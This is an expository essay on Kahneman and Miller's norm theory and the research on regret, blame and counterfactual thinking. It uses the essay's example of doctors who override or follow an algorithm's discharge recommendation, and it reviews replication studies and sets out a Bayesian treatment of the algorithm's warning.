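# Norm theory and counterfactual thinking when professionals override algorithmic recommendations

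## Norm theory and the question it raises about overriding an algorithm

Norm theory is a psychological account of how people judge whether an event was normal or strange after it happens. It also offers a reason why some misfortunes hurt more than others that are just as bad. Kahneman and Miller (1986) introduced the theory in *Norm Theory*, arguing that a bad outcome provokes stronger feeling when it follows an unusual choice, because it is easy to imagine the usual choice instead.

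Doctors, judges and auditors increasingly have to decide whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation. If people have come to see following it as usual, rejecting it is an unusual choice. Norm theory then predicts that a professional who rejects the recommendation and turns out wrong will feel worse, and perhaps look worse, than one who follows it and turns out wrong.

Suppose two hospitals use the same algorithm to help decide which emergency patients can go home. At one, a man comes in with chest pain, and the algorithm recommends keeping him overnight. Dr. Overton examines him, disagrees and discharges him. The man collapses at home that night. At the other hospital, a man comes in with much the same symptoms, and the algorithm recommends discharging him. Dr. Follett examines him, agrees and sends him home, where he collapses too. Both hospitals had a free bed.

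The two doctors made the same decision about the same sort of patient, with the same result. Many people would still expect Overton to feel worse. Overton can easily think "If only I had kept him in," because the algorithm had already recommended that. To have the same thought, Follett has to imagine disagreeing with both the algorithm and the examination. Colleagues reviewing the two cases may well also find the alternative easier to imagine in Overton's case.

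One possible explanation is that Overton departed from what doctors in that hospital normally do. A simpler one is that Overton had a warning that came true, while Follett had none. The example cannot separate these explanations, because the collapse makes both discharges look like mistakes but also makes the algorithm's recommendation to Overton look right and its recommendation to Follett look wrong.

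### Regret, blame and liability

Here, a *recommendation* is the course of action, classification or risk warning that an algorithm gives a professional who makes the final decision. The professional *follows* it by deciding in line with it and *overrides* it by deciding against it. A *counterfactual thought* is a thought about how things would have gone if something had been different.

*Regret* is the decision-maker's painful feeling that another choice would have gone better. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, treat it as a form of self-blame with two preconditions: the person contributed to the outcome, and a different decision would have improved it. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Janet Landman, the Tooth Fairy forgets a child's tooth, and the child feels disappointed while the parents feel regret. Similarly, the family of Overton's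 patient can be frightened or furious about the discharge, but only Overton can regret it.

*Blame* is an observer's judgment that the decision-maker is at fault for the outcome. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) separates it from anger because blame needs a warrant. According to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), observers judging unintended harm ask whether the person should have prevented it and then whether the person could have. Both doctors could have prevented the harm, because each hospital had a free bed. So if a recommendation changes how much blame Overton gets, it probably does so by changing whether observers think Overton should have prevented the harm.

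A *liability judgment* is narrower still. It is a juror's view, in a real or mock trial, on whether a professional breached the legal duty of care. Courts test that against the *standard of care*, the treatment or conduct that competent members of the profession would ordinarily provide. A juror might think Overton foolish and still find that many competent doctors would have sent the man home.

### How an event brings its alternatives to mind

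Kahneman and Miller proposed that people form much of the standard for judging an event after it happens, when the event brings to mind the things they compare it with. Psychologists at the time generally supposed that people judge events against expectations they already hold. Expectations still matter in Kahneman and Miller's account, because if someone predicted an outcome, the prediction becomes part of the comparison. But an event that nobody predicted can also seem perfectly normal if it doesn't bring a strong alternative to mind.

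In one of their examples, a restaurant diner tastes the soup and winces. A moment later, another guest served from the same tureen stifles a cry. An onlooker who had made no prediction will not find the cry surprising, because it brings the wince to mind and the two make sense together.

Kahneman and Miller call the event a *probe* and what it brings to mind an *evoked set*. Some members of the set are memories. After hearing of the collapse, Overton may recall other patients with chest pain who went home and were fine. Other members are things that never happened, which the mind constructs on the spot. Kahneman and Miller describe a man named Marty, fond of his aunt and given to emotional displays, who does not cry at her funeral. This can surprise an observer even if Marty rarely cries and nobody else at the funeral cried either, because the observer compares his behavior with an imagined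 alternative in which he cries, not with a memory.

The alternatives come to mind with different strengths, and the theory adds them up. Take any feature of the event, such as what the doctor did with the patient, and let $A(x)$ stand for the total availability of the value $x$ across everything in the evoked set. The normality of $x$ is then

$$N(x) = \frac{A(x)}{\max_y A(y)}$$

so that the most available value scores 1 and everything else scores some fraction of that. (Kahneman and Miller give the rule in words and a diagram; the symbols are only shorthand.) The *norm* for that feature is this whole function.

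Normality in this sense differs from probability. Kahneman and Miller note that one value can become more normal without any other becoming less so, which is impossible for probabilities. For example, suppose that after the collapse "sent home" has an availability of 10 and "kept overnight" an availability of 4 (the numbers are invented). Their normalities are 1 and 0.4. If the availability of "kept overnight" then rises to 8, its normality doubles to 0.8, while that of "sent home" stays at 1. If the same numbers were frequencies, the share of patients sent home would fall from 71% to 56%. An alternative to a choice can therefore become vivid without anybody coming to think the choice itself rare or odd. Overton's hospital may discharge such patients every day, and it can still be painfully easy to picture this one in a bed upstairs.

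People have limited control over which alternatives come to mind. They can deliberately add one, but they struggle to remove one that has already occurred to them. Kahneman and Miller imagine someone reading out that an athlete called Brian weighs 102 kg, converting this to 280 pounds, and then correcting the figure to 220. They expected listeners to go on thinking of Brian as somewhat too big. They inferred this from earlier research on discredited beliefs and did not test it with the Brian example. If they were right, judging a recommendation mistaken does not remove it from a doctor's mind.

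### Which features people change

According to the paper, an event can seem abnormal even though it calls up things that resemble it, because those alternatives have to share only some of its features and the rest are free to vary. A feature's *mutability* is how easily people can imagine it being different. To mentally undo the collapse, many people would imagine that the patient had been kept in, but few would imagine him twenty years younger.

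The rule that matters most for overriding an algorithm is that people more readily turn an exception into the routine than the routine into an exception. The evidence for it came from Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, a technical report that became a book chapter the following year. They gave students at the University of British Columbia a story about a Mr. Jones, a 47-year-old banking executive. On his way home from work Jones braked for an amber light, waited, set off again and died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version Jones had left work at his regular time but had taken an unusual route, along the shore, to enjoy the view. In the other he had taken his regular route but had left early to do some chores at home. The students then completed the sentence that the family must often have begun, "If only…". Their first completions changed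 the following things:

| What the completion changed | Unusual route, usual time | Usual route, unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time of leaving work | 2 | 16 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The teenager's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

Of the 59 completions that changed the route or the time, 49 replaced the unusual with the usual, which is the basis for the "over 80%" that Kahneman and Miller later reported. This tendency was much stronger for the route (33 to 2) than for the time (16 to 8). In the version where Jones left early, the amber light and the teenager together drew more completions than the route and the time did. The amber light completions also fit the rule somewhat poorly, because the story says that Jones habitually braked hard at such lights, so many students were undoing a routine.

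No student mentioned that Jones would have driven through safely if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. Kahneman and Tversky compared the pattern to cross-country skiing. Changes that replace something surprising with something normal are downhill and come easily, while changes that add something unlikely are uphill and harder. Replacing one arbitrary value with another, such as arriving a few seconds earlier or later, is a move on the flat, and people rarely make it.

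Other rules govern what people change when they imagine a different outcome, and several suggest that people would change what the doctor did in both hospitals. People tend to change whatever they are paying attention to. When Kahneman and Tversky retold the accident with more about the teenager, 68% of the students who answered for his relatives removed him from the scene, against 28% of those who answered for Jones's relatives. Kahneman and Miller add that people more readily imagine a performance going better than worse. They asked 92 people about two tennis players who had each lost on a tie-break, one to an opponent's ace and the other through his own unforced error, and 85% expected the player who made the error to dwell on it more. They also suggest that the later of two events is easier to change than the earlier.

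A discharge decision comes late in the story, attention falls on the doctor who made it, and a better decision is easy to picture. This would explain why people dwell on the doctor's choice rather than the illness, but it applies equally to Follett and Overton. Of these rules, only the one about exceptions could distinguish the two doctors, and only if overriding the algorithm counts as an exception.

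### Why the unusual choice hurts more

Kahneman and Miller link mutability to emotion. They hypothesize that people respond more emotionally to an event when its causes are abnormal, an effect they call emotional amplification. In most of their demonstrations, two people suffer the same misfortune after different sequences of events, and respondents say which of the two is more upset.

In the clearest of these scenarios, two travellers share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of 138 respondents, 96% thought the man who missed his flight by five minutes would be more upset. Both men had expected to miss their planes, and both did, so neither probability nor disappointed expectation can explain the answer. The man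 whose flight was delayed can more easily imagine having caught it, because he needed to arrive only five minutes earlier rather than thirty.

The same logic applies to unusual actions. Mr. Adams has an accident on his regular route home, and Mr. White has a similar one on a route he takes only when he wants a change of scenery. Of 92 respondents, 82% thought White would be more upset.

In another scenario, a different Mr. Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers, while Mr. Smith often does. Each man gives a lift to a stranger, who robs him. Most respondents (88%) said Jones would feel greater regret, but 77% said other people would criticise Smith more severely. Kahneman and Miller concluded that regret cannot simply be internalised blame from other people.

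Kahneman explained the split more fully in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Regret and blame come from comparisons with different norms. The man who almost never stops for hitchhikers compares what he did yesterday with his own habits, and it stands out. An observer compares both men with conventional ideas of reasonable behaviour, and by that measure the man who keeps taking the risk looks worse. Similarly, a doctor who overrides the algorithm for the first time in years may feel more regret than a colleague who does it weekly, while the colleague attracts more criticism. Findings about regret therefore do not automatically apply to blame, or vice versa.

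Respondents had to pick one man or the other, so the 88% figure measures how many people agreed, not how large they thought the difference was. They were also guessing at a stranger's feelings. The 77% were predicting what others would criticise, which is different from blaming Smith themselves.

Mutability can also affect observers' own judgments, at least when they involve sympathy. Kahneman and Miller report a study by Miller and Cathy McFarland in which people recommended compensation for a man badly injured in a shop robbery. They recommended over $100,000 more when he was in a shop he did not normally use, because his regular one was closed, than when he was in his usual shop. They rated the chance of getting shot as equally low in both places. The study shows that the effect is not confined to the person who made the choice, although compensating a victim is quite different from condemning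 a doctor.

### Three things called a norm

The word "norm" causes confusion in this literature because it has several meanings. Kahneman and Miller use it for the set of alternatives that an event brings to mind, which involves no rule. Elsewhere in social psychology, it usually refers to something about a group. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes *descriptive norms*, what most people do, from *injunctive norms*, what people approve or disapprove of and so expect of one another. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of.

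What people disapprove of and what they commonly do can still differ. In one experiment, visitors returning to a hospital car park found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the researchers had scattered litter on the floor, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill there, compared with 11% when the floor was clean. Society's disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both cases, but the visitors saw different evidence of what other people had been doing.

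A group's habits and rules can shape the norm in Kahneman and Miller's sense, since both affect which alternatives come to mind. A person's own history can also shape it, as with the hitchhikers. Kahneman and Miller assume that even a single example is enough to set up a norm, as when seeing one unfamiliar insect sets a person's idea of how big the species is.

The 1986 paper never specified which of these sources made a choice "normal", and Feldman complains in *What is normal?* (2019) that this left the term ambiguous. Feldman reads the hitchhiker example as containing two kinds of normality, Jones's own past behaviour and society's view of picking up strangers. Feldman and Albarracín had already proposed, in *Norm theory and the action-effect* (2017), separating a person's past behaviour, the behaviour people expect in a given role or situation (a goalkeeper should dive), and general social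 norms. By their account, research after 1986 mostly took "normal" to mean the person's own habits, and they set out to test social norms directly.

Even careful experiments can mix descriptive and injunctive norms. Feldman asked some participants to imagine a society where nearly everyone is proactive (a descriptive norm) and strongly values action over inaction (an injunctive norm), so any effect on regret could come from either.

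The distinction has practical consequences for algorithms. Suppose the doctors at Overton's hospital dismiss nine out of ten recommendations to keep a patient overnight, but hospital policy requires a written reason for every override. The descriptive norm is then to override, while the injunctive norm favours following the recommendation. Neither norm determines what Overton will think of on hearing about the collapse, which may still be the bed upstairs. Telling participants in an experiment that most doctors use the tool changes a descriptive norm, and telling them about the policy changes an injunctive one. To find out about the norm in Kahneman and Miller's sense, the experimenter would have to do something closer to what Kahneman and Tversky did, and ask people how they would finish "If only…".

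### Does a recommendation enter the norm?

In the 2011 book Kahneman recast the theory in terms of defaults. Someone who departs from the default can easily imagine having kept to it, and that comparison is painful if things go badly. The wording of a question may be enough to set the default. In a computer version of blackjack, some players had to answer "Do you wish to hit?" and others "Do you wish to stand?" Whichever question they got, players who said yes and then lost felt much more regret than players who said no and lost.

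Kahneman also describes a physician who can give a gravely ill patient either the normal treatment or an unusual one that might offer better odds. If the physician chooses the unusual treatment and the patient dies, the physician risks regret, blame and perhaps a lawsuit. The default in that example comes from the medical profession's experience with many patients. An algorithm's recommendation, by contrast, concerns one patient and comes from a tool that the profession may not have embraced, and the doctor is free to reject it. It might still set a default, as the blackjack question did. Or it might be one more piece of evidence, like a blood test, that leaves the doctor's own judgment as the default.

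Does a recommendation become part of the norm against which people judge a professional's choice? If it does, overriding it is the exception, and Overton suffers partly for departing from the expected course. Otherwise, Overton suffers for ignoring a warning that came true, and ignoring the same warning from an experienced nurse might have been just as damaging.

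## How well norm theory has held up in experiments

Whether a recommendation can become part of the norm matters only if departing from a norm has the effects that Kahneman and Miller described. Psychologists have tested those effects for four decades, mostly by giving people short stories about accidents and crimes. The theory has predicted regret well and compensation poorly, and researchers still dispute its bearing on blame.

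### Regret after unusual behaviour

Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated three of the earliest experiments in two studies, each with 342 Americans from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They registered their plans before collecting data, which made it harder to select favourable results afterwards. In the first study, 92% of participants expected the man who almost never picks up hitchhikers to feel greater regret after the robbery, compared with 88% in 1986. For the driver who had an accident on an unusual route home, the figures were 81% and 82%.

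The split between regret and criticism also replicated. This time 91% of participants, up from 77%, expected other people to criticize the man who often picks up hitchhikers more. Participants also rated the two drivers' accidents as almost equally random (5.74 and 5.67 on a seven-point scale), so they probably did not think the driver on the unusual route had taken a bigger risk.

Like the original figures, these percentages measure agreement, not the size of the effect. A stricter test shows each participant one version and compares the average ratings. Researchers usually report the result as

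$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{unusual}} - \bar{x}_{\text{usual}}}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings within the groups. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.5 means that a random reader of the unusual version gives a higher rating than a random reader of the usual one about 64% of the time.

In Kutscher and Feldman's third experiment, participants read about a Mr. Paul, who walks in on a robbery at a convenience store and loses the use of his right arm to a gunshot. Some read that he was in his usual store, some that he had gone to a different one for a change of pace, and some that he had gone to a different one because his usual store was closed for renovations. Participants expected more regret when he was in a different store, with a $d$ of 0.50 in the first study and 0.56 in the second. The effect was larger when he had chosen the change (0.60 and 0.75),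 but it remained when the closure had forced it on him (0.36 and 0.35).

Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman (2020), in *Impact of past behavior normality*, pooled 48 studies of what psychologists now call the *exceptionality effect*, the stronger reaction to a bad outcome that follows an unusual act. They used $g$, a version of $d$ corrected for small samples. The 13 studies with side-by-side comparisons gave an average of 1.98. The 35 experiments in which people judged one case at a time gave 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.79. Those 35 break down as follows:

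| What participants judged | Effect ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regret or other negative feeling | 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.92 |
| Counterfactual thoughts | 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.70 |
| The victim's self-blame | 0.44 | 0.18 to 0.69 |
| Compensation for the victim | 0.39 | 0.11 to 0.66 |
| Punishment for the offender | 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.73 |

Journals may have favoured positive results, but probably not enough to create the effect. One check suggested that eight weaker studies were missing, but most of the corrected estimates stayed between 0.55 and 0.60. The five unpublished studies also had about the same average as the published ones.

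The second row of the table fits the theory poorly. If unusual acts cause more regret only because the alternatives come to mind more easily, the effect on counterfactual thoughts should be at least as large as the effect on regret, but it looks smaller. The intervals overlap, though, and only five experiments measured counterfactual thoughts, so this doesn't refute the proposed mechanism. Still, the evidence for the effect on regret is better than the evidence for Kahneman and Miller's explanation of it.

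A more serious limit for anybody interested in algorithms is that Fillon and colleagues included only studies of people who departed from their own past behaviour. They left out studies of social norms and of departures from defaults that were not also habits. A recommendation from a newly installed algorithm is closer to the cases they left out.

### Regret and what other people do

Feldman and Albarracín tested the role of social norms in four experiments, using an old story about two investors. Paul keeps his shares and George switches his, and each learns that he would have been much better off doing the opposite. People usually expect George to feel worse, a finding known as the *action effect*. Kahneman and Miller suggested that this happens because doing nothing seems more normal than acting. If so, the effect should shrink when acting is the norm.

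Expected regret varied with the norms of the workplace. In the first experiment, 76 participants read that Paul and George traded for a financial firm. When the firm valued caution, 88% expected George to feel more regret than Paul, compared with 72% when participants knew nothing about the firm's preferences and 56% when it valued initiative. A second experiment, with 154 people, described the habits and values of the two men's colleagues instead of company policy, and the corresponding figures were 87%, 71% and 48%.

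Feldman and Albarracín call that last figure a reversal, but it is close to an even split. Their third experiment comes closer to showing a reversal. Participants imagined living in an active or a passive society and making one of the two investment decisions, which led to a loss. They then rated their likely regret from 0 to 6. In the passive society, they expected far more regret after switching (5.46) than after staying put (2.30). In the active society, they expected more regret after staying put (4.89) than after switching (4.16), but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.098). So a social norm can cancel the usual pattern of regret and might reverse it.

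The fourth experiment (329 participants) was an attempt to rule out fear of disapproval. Paul and George were now cousins whose family would see the results of their investments but never learn what either had decided. The family's norms still shifted expected regret ($d$ = 0.56 between an active family and a passive one). This suggests people can regret departing from a norm even when nobody will find out. However, the story still mixed descriptive and injunctive norms.

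Changing the norm did not affect every judgment. In the second experiment, 77% of participants held George more responsible than Paul for the bad outcome of his decision, and the firm's norms did not reliably change that judgment. In the fourth, the norms did not reliably affect how justified either decision seemed. If the same is true of professionals, a hospital that made following an algorithm normal could increase the regret of overriding it without making the override seem less justified.

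Medical decisions may also be harder to shift than investment decisions. Feldman and Albarracín describe earlier work on vaccination in which one team varied what people believed was the standard treatment and another varied what those close to them did. Neither change affected whether people preferred to act or not. Feldman and Albarracín suspect that existing norms about vaccination were too strong for a line in a questionnaire to change.

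### Compensation for the victim

The robbery story comes from Miller and McFarland's 1986 compensation study, which was meant to be the first empirical test of norm theory. Its 163 participants gave larger awards when the man was in an unusual store. Kutscher and Feldman calculate an effect size of $d$ = 0.36, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero (0.03 to 0.68).

They could not reproduce the effect. In their first study, $d$ was 0.09. They wondered whether telling participants that a typical award was $500,000 had suppressed the effect, since many answers had clustered at that figure. For the second study, they removed the figure and the comprehension questions, and at the original authors' suggestion they made clear that the money was for psychological as well as physical harm. Answers spread out much more, but $d$ was only 0.05. The same participants expected the man to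 feel more regret in the unusual store.

The upper ends of the two confidence intervals are 0.31 and 0.28, so the new results are consistent with a small effect but not with one as large as the original estimate. However, Miller and McFarland never published the full text of the story, so Kutscher and Feldman had to reconstruct it. They suggest that people setting an award may try to assess the harm objectively, as a judge would, and pay less attention to how the victim feels.

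Other experiments have found that unusual circumstances raise awards. In *A Tale of 2 Curries* (1992), Macrae reported that participants awarded victims more compensation when accidents followed exceptional circumstances, such as when a customer got food poisoning at a restaurant they had never tried before. The pooled estimate of 0.39 is also positive. But the larger and stricter tests deserve more weight. Macrae's groups had only about 20 people each, and Fillon and colleagues cite a further preregistered replication of the robbery experiment that did not find the link.

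Ball (2004), in *An Investigation of Biased Depictions of Normality in Counterfactual Scenario Studies*, objected that a story about a man taking an unusual route has to mention the usual one, whereas a story about the usual route can leave the alternative out. Readers may mentally undo the unusual act because they have just read what else he could have done. Ball gave 67 students six stories from earlier experiments and added a new version of each, in which the victim considers doing something different and then does the usual thing.

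When people who had read a story about a mugging completed "If only…", 30% mentioned the man's route if he had simply taken his usual one. That rose to 90% if he had thought about going another way and 91% if he had actually done so, so mentioning the alternative accounted for nearly all of the increase. In the story of Mr. Jones's car accident, however, few students mentioned the route in any version.

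Ball's evidence on people's judgments is weaker. The original main results replicated for only two of the six stories, with 22 or 23 students in each group, and two follow-ups with 208 students each gave inconsistent results about sentencing. Still, the objection applies directly to algorithms, because a recommendation spells out an alternative whether or not anyone considers following it normal.

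### Cause and blame

A doctor who discharges a patient against an algorithm's advice is more like the person who causes an injury in these experiments' stories than the person who suffers it. The experiments provide much less evidence about those who cause harm. Fillon and colleagues' review has no category for how much observers blame the person who made the choice. The punishment studies it covers mostly varied whether the victim, rather than the offender, had done something unusual.

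One exception, which Ball describes, is an experiment by Turley, Sanna and Reiter (1995) on sentencing for rape. Participants sentenced the offender to nearly four more years when he had spent the evening in a bar he knew well than when he had spent it in one new to him. Turley and colleagues thought familiar surroundings suggested greater intent. One experiment about a deliberate crime cannot settle how people judge an honest mistake, but the result is evidence against the idea that observers always punish people more harshly for departing from routine.

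A more general reason for doubt is that the event people mentally undo is often not the one they call the cause. Mandel and Lehman (1996), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability*, asked about both in three studies. When participants imagined a different outcome, they mostly changed things that someone could have controlled, and they named the same things when asked how the outcome could have been prevented. When asked about causes, they named things that tend to go together with such outcomes. In the car accident story, most participants undid something Mr. Jones had done, such as taking the shore road or braking at the amber light, but they mainly attributed the accident to the intoxicated driver who hit him.

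Mandel (2009), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, measured blame, which Mandel and Lehman had not. He asked 80 students to rate both drivers from 0 to 8. They thought Jones's choice of route was about as controllable as the other man's reckless driving (4.95 and 4.90), but much less of a cause (1.74 and 6.24). Blame ratings followed the same pattern as the causal ratings (3.38 for Jones and 6.55 for the reckless driver), and how controllable a driver's behaviour seemed did not predict how much blame he got. This makes sense if, as Malle and colleagues propose, observers ask what someone should have done as well as what he could have done, since Jones could have taken another road but had no duty to.

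If imagining that someone had acted differently increases blame, people asked to imagine this should give higher ratings of blame. Mandel (2003), in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, compared people who thought about what someone could have done differently with people who thought about what that person actually did. Across three experiments with 448 students, those who imagined alternatives did not give reliably higher ratings of cause, preventability, blame and control. In one experiment, participants recalled an event from their own lives, and both kinds of thinking raised their ratings of another person compared with no instruction. Paying attention to someone may therefore be enough to make that person seem more responsible.

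Other researchers have found effects on blame. In a mock trial that Ball recounts, Nyla Branscombe and colleagues showed participants a video of a lawyer's closing argument. Participants blamed a rape victim more and her attacker less when the lawyer imagined the victim acting differently ("If only she had driven her own car") than when the lawyer imagined the attacker acting differently. Attention could also explain this result, because the lawyer was talking about a different person in each version. Attention is harder to use as an explanation for a later study by Mandel and Mandeep Dhami. Prisoners who thought about how the events leading to their imprisonment might have gone differently blamed themselves more than prisoners who thought about what had happened. However, this study measured self-blame, which is closer to regret than to an observer's judgment.

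The two sides may be describing parts of a longer process. Mandel and Spellman, in *When Possibility Informs Reality*, suggest that imagining alternatives can change how likely people think those alternatives were, which can then change their beliefs about what causes what. For example, someone who imagines a patient staying in hospital might become more convinced that patients like him survive when they stay, and then see the discharge as the cause of his death. Unusual choices may also attract more blame because they look freer. Fillon, Lantian and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptionality Effect in Agency*, found that people attribute more free will to an unusual choice than to a routine one, provided that circumstances did not force it. However, ratings of free will do not directly measure blame.

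### What to assume about professionals

Nearly all of these participants were students or online workers reading a few paragraphs about strangers. Most predicted someone else's regret and had nothing at stake. A doctor knows which options were realistic, remembers similar patients and may have to explain the decision to colleagues or a court. Any of these differences could strengthen or outweigh the effect of an unusual choice.

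It is reasonable to expect that professionals who depart from an established personal routine will anticipate more regret if things go badly, and that others will expect them to feel more regret. A sensible starting guess is a moderate effect, closer to half a standard deviation than to the near-unanimous answers to the hitchhiker question. Departing from what colleagues do probably has a similar effect, though fewer studies have tested this. There is no comparable evidence for a starting guess about blame, so a claim that observers will condemn a doctor for departing from the norm needs evidence from experiments that measure blame directly.

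## What the theory predicts for algorithmic advice, and the rival explanations

Kahneman and Miller wrote about hitchhikers and missed flights, not about software. To get from their theory to the prediction that Dr. Overton will fare worse than Dr. Follett, three links have to hold:

1. The recommendation sets the norm, so that doctors and the people judging them treat following it as the expected course.
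2. When an override ends badly, the better alternative is easier to imagine than it is when following ends badly.
3. That ease increases the doctor's regret, the blame from observers, or both.

Any of these can fail without the others. If everybody at the hospital ignores the algorithm, following it isn't the expected course. If the man would have died in the hospital too, there is no better alternative to imagine. Even if the thought "If only I had kept him in" comes to mind at once, earlier experiments give more reason to expect regret than blame.

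Kahneman and Miller did expect an effect on blame. They proposed that people see a feature as a stronger cause when they can easily imagine alternatives to it than when they can't, even if the two features are equally important. They used this to explain why people blame victims of violence. Accounts of an attack often leave the attacker's behaviour in the background, so people imagine the victim acting differently. Colleagues who take a patient's illness as given and discuss only the discharge might blame the doctor for the same reason, whether the doctor is Overton or Follett.

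### Two ways the alternative could come to mind

Overriding may be unusual at Overton's hospital, in which case imagining that Overton had kept the patient in restores the routine, just as imagining Mr. Jones on his regular route home does. Alternatively, the thought may come easily just because the words "keep overnight" are in Overton's record, while Follett's record contains nothing similar.

The difference matters most where overriding is common. If Overton's colleagues reject most recommendations to keep a patient in, imagining the case without the override means replacing a routine with an exception, which people seldom do. But the recommendation is still on record as a ready-made alternative, and in Ball's mugging story, readers were much more likely to imagine the victim taking a different route when the story mentioned one.

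Wording can also determine what people treat as changeable. In Kahneman and Miller's example, "It was Tom who set fire to the hotel" prompts listeners to take the fire for granted and think of other culprits, while "It was a hotel that Tom set on fire" prompts them to think of other buildings. Similarly, a recommendation to keep a patient overnight may draw attention to where the patient spent the night and away from, say, the choice of blood test.

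Both routes fit the 1986 theory, in which a norm consists of whatever comes to mind, but only the first supports the claim that following the algorithm has become the expected course. If the written alternative explains the whole gap between the doctors, a crossed-out order in the patient's notes might have the same effect. A study could test this by printing both options on every doctor's screen and highlighting the recommended one. Follett would then have a written alternative too, and the gap should shrink if the written alternative was causing it.

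### The recommendation as evidence

A simpler explanation, which doesn't rely on a norm, is that the algorithm's output is information about the patient, and a doctor who disregards good information may be careless.

Suppose that 10% of patients with chest pain will collapse if they go home. The algorithm has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the patients who would collapse, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged. Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

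| | Would collapse | Would be fine | Total | Risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 | 1.2% |

Half of the flags are wrong (a false discovery rate of 50%), but a flagged patient is still about 41 times as likely to collapse as an unflagged one. Based on the algorithm's output alone, Overton is discharging a patient with a 50% risk of collapse, and Follett is discharging one with a 1.2% risk. Observers could reasonably blame Overton more because of this difference, even if they don't care how often other doctors follow the algorithm.

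The doctors did examine their patients, of course. It is easiest to include this by using odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't. A flag multiplies the odds of collapse by the ratio of true-positive to false-positive rates:

$$\underbrace{\frac{0.10}{0.90}}_{\text{odds before}} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.90}{0.10}}_{\text{effect of the flag}} = \underbrace{1}_{\text{odds after}}$$

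Odds of 1 correspond to the 50% in the table. If an examination is exactly as informative as the algorithm and its errors are independent of the algorithm's, a reassuring result divides the odds by nine. For Overton's patient, this cancels the effect of the flag and returns the risk to the original 10%. Follett's examination agreed with the algorithm, so that patient's risk falls to about 0.14%, and Overton is still sending home the patient at much higher risk. To lower that risk to the 1.2% of an unflagged patient, Overton's examination would have to be as informative as two such algorithms combined.

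If only 1% of patients would collapse, the same algorithm flags nine of them along with 99 healthy people. Since 11 out of 12 flags are then wrong, overriding one is much easier to defend. If people treat the recommendation as evidence, they should blame Overton less when they learn that most of the algorithm's flags are false alarms.

A warning can also affect counterfactual thoughts directly, which makes this explanation harder to distinguish from norm theory. Gilbert, Tenney, Holland and colleagues (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, found that people see someone with relevant knowledge as more of a cause of an accident than someone who behaved identically without it. In one experiment, a woman destroys her own tulips when her lawnmower malfunctions. Participants rated her as more of a cause if her mechanic had told her that the mower was unreliable.

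In another experiment, participants first listed four ways the tulips might have survived. They did this easily whether or not Julia had received the warning. But when she had received it, they listed more changes that they thought she could have controlled, and the number of these changes predicted how strongly they saw her as a cause. So if people say "If only Overton had kept him in," they may be responding to the warning rather than to any departure from routine.

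The researchers also told participants about Josh, who lends his car to a friend who then crashes it. Participants rated Josh as more of a cause of the crash if he knew the brakes were faulty. If he knew but had warned his friend, they rated him almost as low as if he had known nothing, although she still crashed. By analogy, Overton might escape some of the blame by telling the patient about the algorithm's warning and explaining when to come back. The discharge would still be an override, so if only the override mattered, this conversation should make little difference.

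### Whether the doctor can justify the choice

Suppose Overton had repeated the tests and called a cardiologist before discharging the patient. Norm theory gives no obvious reason for this to reduce regret, but *decision justification theory* does. *Regret in Decision Making* (Connolly and Zeelenberg, 2002) introduced this theory, which divides regret into two components. One comes from comparing the outcome with a better one, and the other is self-blame for a poor choice.

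*Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2005) further divides regret into regret about the outcome, the option chosen and the way of choosing it. A patient can regret that a cancer has returned without regretting the decision to forgo extra treatment. Similarly, Overton could be distraught about the collapse and still think the discharge was reasonable.

Connolly and Reb describe an experiment about a football coach whose team loses a match. People expected the coach to feel more regret after changing the line-up than after keeping it if the team had won beforehand, but less if it had lost. Connolly and Reb take this as evidence that justification matters, since past defeats are a reason for change. The result also fits norm theory, because people expect coaches to change a losing team.

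*The Effects of Action, Normality, and Decision Carefulness on Anticipated Regret* (Reb and Connolly, 2007) tests the theories against each other more directly. In the first study, 76 American students read about mothers deciding whether to vaccinate a child against flu. Either the vaccine or the flu then made the child ill for almost three weeks. The students imagined being each mother and rated their regret from 0 to 10.

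The first mother's average rating was about the same whether she had done what most people she knew did (7.50) or the opposite (7.48). The ratings differed only after the students had read about both mothers, averaging 7.09 for the usual choice and 7.68 for the unusual one. Students who saw a larger difference in how justifiable the two decisions were also tended to expect a larger difference in regret.

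Care in making the decision had a more consistent effect. In a second study, with 180 students, expected regret averaged 5.64 when the mother had consulted doctors, read medical journals and thought hard. It was 7.67 when she had done none of this, and 7.56 when the story left out how she had decided. A version with 190 students in Singapore produced a smaller difference in the same direction.

In the final study, the researchers varied both care and conformity for 166 students. Care again reduced regret (6.49 against 7.52), but following the crowd did not. Average regret was slightly higher for the mother who conformed (7.29) than for the one who did not (6.65), though a gap that size could easily be due to chance. Reb and Connolly conclude that information about care eliminated the effect of normality.

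That conclusion is too strong. Each student in the final study read about only one mother, and the effect had been absent under the same conditions in the first study, so there may have been no effect for the information about care to remove. In the second study, the researchers measured how justifiable a decision seemed by asking about self-blame and reversing the score. Self-blame is so close to regret that a correlation between them is weak evidence of what causes what. There is better evidence that people expect careful decisions to bring less regret, because the researchers tested this by varying care directly.

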